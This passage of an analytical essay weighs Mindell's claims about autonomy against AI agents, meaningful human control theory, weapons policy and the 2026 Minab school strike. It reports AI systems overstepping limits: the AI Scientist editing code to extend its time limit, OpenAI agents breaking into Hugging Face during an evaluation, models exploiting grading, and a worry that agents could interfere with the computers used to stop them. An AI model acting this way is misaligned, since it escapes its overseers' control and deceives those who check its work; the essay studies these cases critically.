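The skills that oversight requires may also fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, and they lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Bainbridge described the loss of practice in 1983, but the paper adds a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them, the model may learn to produce confident plans that tired people will approve.

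The paper's title is very close to Peter Singer's phrase about "pushing humans out of the loop", which Mindell quoted as an example of the myth of linear progress. Yet the paper cites Mindell's earlier book, *Between Human and Machine* (2002), when it warns that people who lose track of what a system is doing can end up outside the loop. I think the two positions are compatible, because Mindell shows that people remain around automated systems, while Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi worry about whether those people can still do their job.

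Much of the paper's evidence comes from studies of other automation, chatbots and essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own boredom. This evidence makes the decline plausible for people who oversee agents but doesn't show how fast it happens. The paper also isn't fully independent of the fieldwork, since Passi co-wrote both. It proposes planting known errors in an agent's work and recording how many the reviewer catches, which would help settle the matter.

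### Useless does not mean harmless

Claim (b), that a machine wholly independent of human direction would be useless, offers little reassurance, because a useful agent can still break its limits while running. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past their time limit in testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, an incident that the independent evaluator METR examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In both cases, people had designed the system and given it a task, so it was inside Mindell's wrapper of human control throughout.

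In 2015 Mindell remarked that a poorly designed robot is more likely to kill you than an evil one. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He sounded far more alarmed than Mindell, but his concern is also a kind of poor design rather than evil. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

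Mindell and Christiano differ over how much damage poor design can do. Christiano's forecast may well be wrong, but Mindell's cases are weak evidence against it. Although people always regained control in those cases, none of the robots could interfere with the computers that people would use to stop it, and AI agents might be able to.

### Whether people rein agents in

Mindell explained claim (c), that people limit autonomy once something is at stake, by saying that engineers can't foresee everything a machine will meet. That explanation is harder to apply to AI agents, because nobody writes out their steps in advance.

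METR has measured how much of this unscripted work AI models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports their time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

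Those hours measure how long the tasks take skilled people, not how long anyone left an agent unattended. The agent may finish much sooner, and one that fails half the time still needs checking. The figures count against Mindell's explanation, since models now complete long tasks that nobody has planned for them step by step. They are much weaker evidence about (c) itself, which concerns what people allow machines to do.

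OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 is a more direct test. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. I would count this as restricting autonomy. It is better evidence for (c) than the space shuttle's manual landings, because OpenAI was responding to an incident, while the landings reflected pilots' preferences.

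It doesn't follow Mindell's pattern exactly, though. He expects people to impose limits when a system leaves the laboratory, but OpenAI imposed these inside the laboratory. The pause in training lasted eleven days. The lasting changes restrict what the models can reach and make them easier to stop, but do not put a person back into each decision. They are closer to the limits on where Waymo's cars may drive than to Armstrong's control of his landing. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, which could be long after the agent's mistake.

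Commercial pressure also discourages close supervision. Passi and Singh observe that the market often rewards agents that finish a job smoothly over agents whose work is easy to inspect. A company therefore has a reason to remove approval steps from its products even while it adds emergency stops to its own laboratory.

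## What the argument implies for meaningful human control

Mindell says that people are always somewhere in the system, but this doesn't establish whether they can direct it and answer for what it does, as meaningful human control requires. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced that term in response to a government promise much like Mindell's claim.

### From individual attacks to tracking and tracing

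In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 note on unmanned aircraft from the minister's department. The note described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The department wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensors. It thought such a drone would be legal if its control system properly applied the laws of war. Even then, a minister could arguably claim to have kept the promise, because somebody would have launched the drone.

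Article 36 replied that a human would set some limits on any weapon's mission, but that this alone was "clearly not sufficient human control". It wanted human control over each attack. The people planning an attack would need to know about the target area, why the system had suggested a particular target, and what the weapon would do there. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

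Others adopted the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that this left unclear whether people were supposed to control a weapon, its critical functions or each use of it.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, try to supply a theory of such control. They cite Mindell by name and agree that we should move away from myths of full autonomy. But they deny that human presence is enough for control, since someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but doesn't control much. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

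Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander relies on a system to detect children at a target, the system tracks their presence only if it would report children when they were there and not otherwise. Its behaviour would also have to change if the commander's reasons changed. A system can perform well and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

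Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who both understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. People are involved at every stage, as Mindell would expect, but none of them both understands the weapon and expects to answer for its effects. Mindell's claim can therefore be true of a weapon that nobody meaningfully controls.

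This account is looser than Article 36's in that it doesn't require an operator to start each attack. A commander could in principle keep control of a weapon that chooses its own targets by using it only where its behaviour is well understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently do this. They also note that control does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is culpable for that reason.

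### Predators, missiles and landmines

Mindell describes Predator crews who sit far from the battlefield but may watch a single farmhouse for hours through a camera, and who form relationships with the troops they support. He says they experience post-traumatic stress disorder at about the same rate as pilots of the Air Force's crewed aircraft. Their involvement fits the view that control does not depend on being nearby, but it doesn't show that they had control, because someone can be deeply involved in an attack while relying on faulty intelligence.

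Mindell treats a guided missile as an example of autonomy within human aims, because a person aims and releases it before its automatic functions take over. He describes landmines as autonomous too, but "without a lot of discrimination", and says many people think they cross an ethical line. His wrapper of human control does not explain the difference, since people design and deploy both. Tracking explains it better. A missile usually lands soon after somebody decides to fire it, so the reasons for firing probably still apply. A landmine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and it may still explode years after the war that gave someone a reason to lay it.

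### A helicopter that a Marine could turn away

Tracking and tracing tell engineers what to achieve, but not how. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four properties to design for:

1. The system has an explicit set of situations in which it may operate, based on what it ought to do as well as what it can do.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
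3. People have enough ability and authority to control the system to match their responsibility for it.
4. Every action of the AI can be linked to human decisions, and the people who make those decisions know they are responsible.

The group, which includes van den Hoven, arrived at these properties through discussion rather than testing. Matching responsibility to ability and authority is the most useful of the four for judging Mindell's claim, because it rules out keeping a person in the system as a scapegoat. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a driver who has final authority over an automated car but has lost track of what is happening on the road.

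The autonomous cargo helicopter that Mindell helped develop with Aurora Flight Sciences is a good example of designing for control. It was part of AACUS, a programme for the US Navy's research office, and used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to find a place to land. When the team described it to Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, they were terrified by the idea of a ten-ton aircraft flying at them with no pilot.

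The Navy required that a Marine on the ground, who was not a pilot, be able to work with the helicopter after 15 minutes of training. The engineers gave the helicopter a few simple, predictable states and hid the complicated algorithms inside them. They generated both the Marine's interface and the mission-management software from the same model of those states. As the helicopter approached, the Marine had about a minute to send it away, make it circle or choose another landing zone. Mindell stresses that a good interface could not have made up for unpredictable behavior by the aircraft.

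This design gave the Marine and the helicopter compatible representations of the task. The four properties also suggest a fair division of responsibility, though Mindell does not draw that inference himself. The Marine could reject a landing zone but couldn't fly the aircraft, so a Marine who approved a bad zone might share the blame, while the engineers should answer for a fault in the flight software. Mindell's team beat Lockheed Martin in a fly-off in 2014, but we can't infer from that how well the arrangement would work under fire.

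An AI agent's work is too open-ended for engineers to copy this design fully, but they could still make a few consequential actions, such as deleting files or sending money, easy for a person to understand and refuse.

### Who takes the blame

People who have responsibility without control may end up in what Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

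Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators' mistakes made the accident worse, but other people had made those mistakes likely.

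Elish also applies the idea to Air France 447 and cites Mindell's book as support for her earlier work on autopilots. Mindell similarly said at Google that airliner interfaces are designed as much to shift liability as to show pilots what the system is doing. If he is right, keeping a person in the loop can serve a manufacturer's legal interests without giving that person much control.

### The strike on Minab

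On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), though other reports give higher totals.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines data from many sources, to help identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

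A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Even with so many people involved, a system that recommends targets can weaken human control without firing a weapon. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such systems may let people offload the decision about whom to kill, even when a human formally makes it.

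The US had classified the school's site as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating the database, The Decoder reports, citing American newspapers.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed:

- Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
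- Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on Palantir's technology. Torpey takes this from an investigation by Bloomberg.
- Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to check it.
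- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. The Next Web reported that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. It also quoted him as saying that a human makes the final decision. If a model's maker cannot find out whether it contributed to a strike, the public has little hope of linking the system's actions to human decisions.

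If the account of the database is right, tracking failed whether or not AI chose the target, because the database would have listed a naval facility regardless of whether children were in the building. The same failure could have happened without AI, and Crootof (2026) compares Minab with earlier US strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. AI could make such errors more dangerous by helping the military act on many more database entries in a day.

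It is too early to call Minab a moral crumple zone. Critics initially blamed AI, which is the reverse of what Elish describes. Minab would become one if the military blamed officers who approved the target but had no practical way to discover the analyst's note. Blaming the people who left the database out of date, or who set a pace that prevented proper checks, would be different, because those people had more control over the cause. "Humans, not AI" could refer to either group.

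US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes may help the military notice when a building has become a school, but they will not by themselves ensure that somebody understands the system's limits and expects to be held accountable for the result.

### Does it help to say there is always a human?

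Critics worry that makers and commanders can use the presence of a human to claim control they don't have. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary inquiry, Enemark observed that people sometimes defend a weapon on the grounds that it is not "fully autonomous". He argued that human control could shrink to a morally unacceptable level long before a weapon became fully autonomous. Mindell's strict definition of full autonomy makes this problem worse because no weapon would meet it, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not apply to any weapon.

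The opposing view is that people can't assign responsibility until they know who was involved. Elish's account of Three Mile Island shows how useful Mindell's questions can be, since she looked beyond the operators to the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices. Without such inquiry, everyone involved could avoid responsibility by blaming the AI.

The two sides are compatible as long as investigators who find a person involved also ask what that person knew, what they could have changed and whether they understood that they were responsible. The critics' worry is realistic, because the British minister promised human control without saying what the human would have to know or do.

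### What the rules require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. Mindell therefore overstated the policy in 2015 when he told an audience at Google that the US always releases weapons under some kind of human approval. He also guessed that the policy would become stricter, because officers who no longer flew aircraft would want to keep deciding whom to kill. The directive governs weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

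Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about what the human needs, requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust them, and override or stop them. This is close to requiring that people have the ability and authority to match their responsibility, although the evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill suggests good design may not be enough. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

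Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. Enemark complains that they often argue about what "autonomy" means instead of which weapons to permit. The expert group's mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. The talks have not yet created a legal duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, and any new protocol would bind only the states that ratify it.

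None of these three would clearly have governed Maven's part in the Minab strike. International humanitarian law did apply, and Opinio Juris notes that it already requires the kind of verification that faster targeting makes harder.
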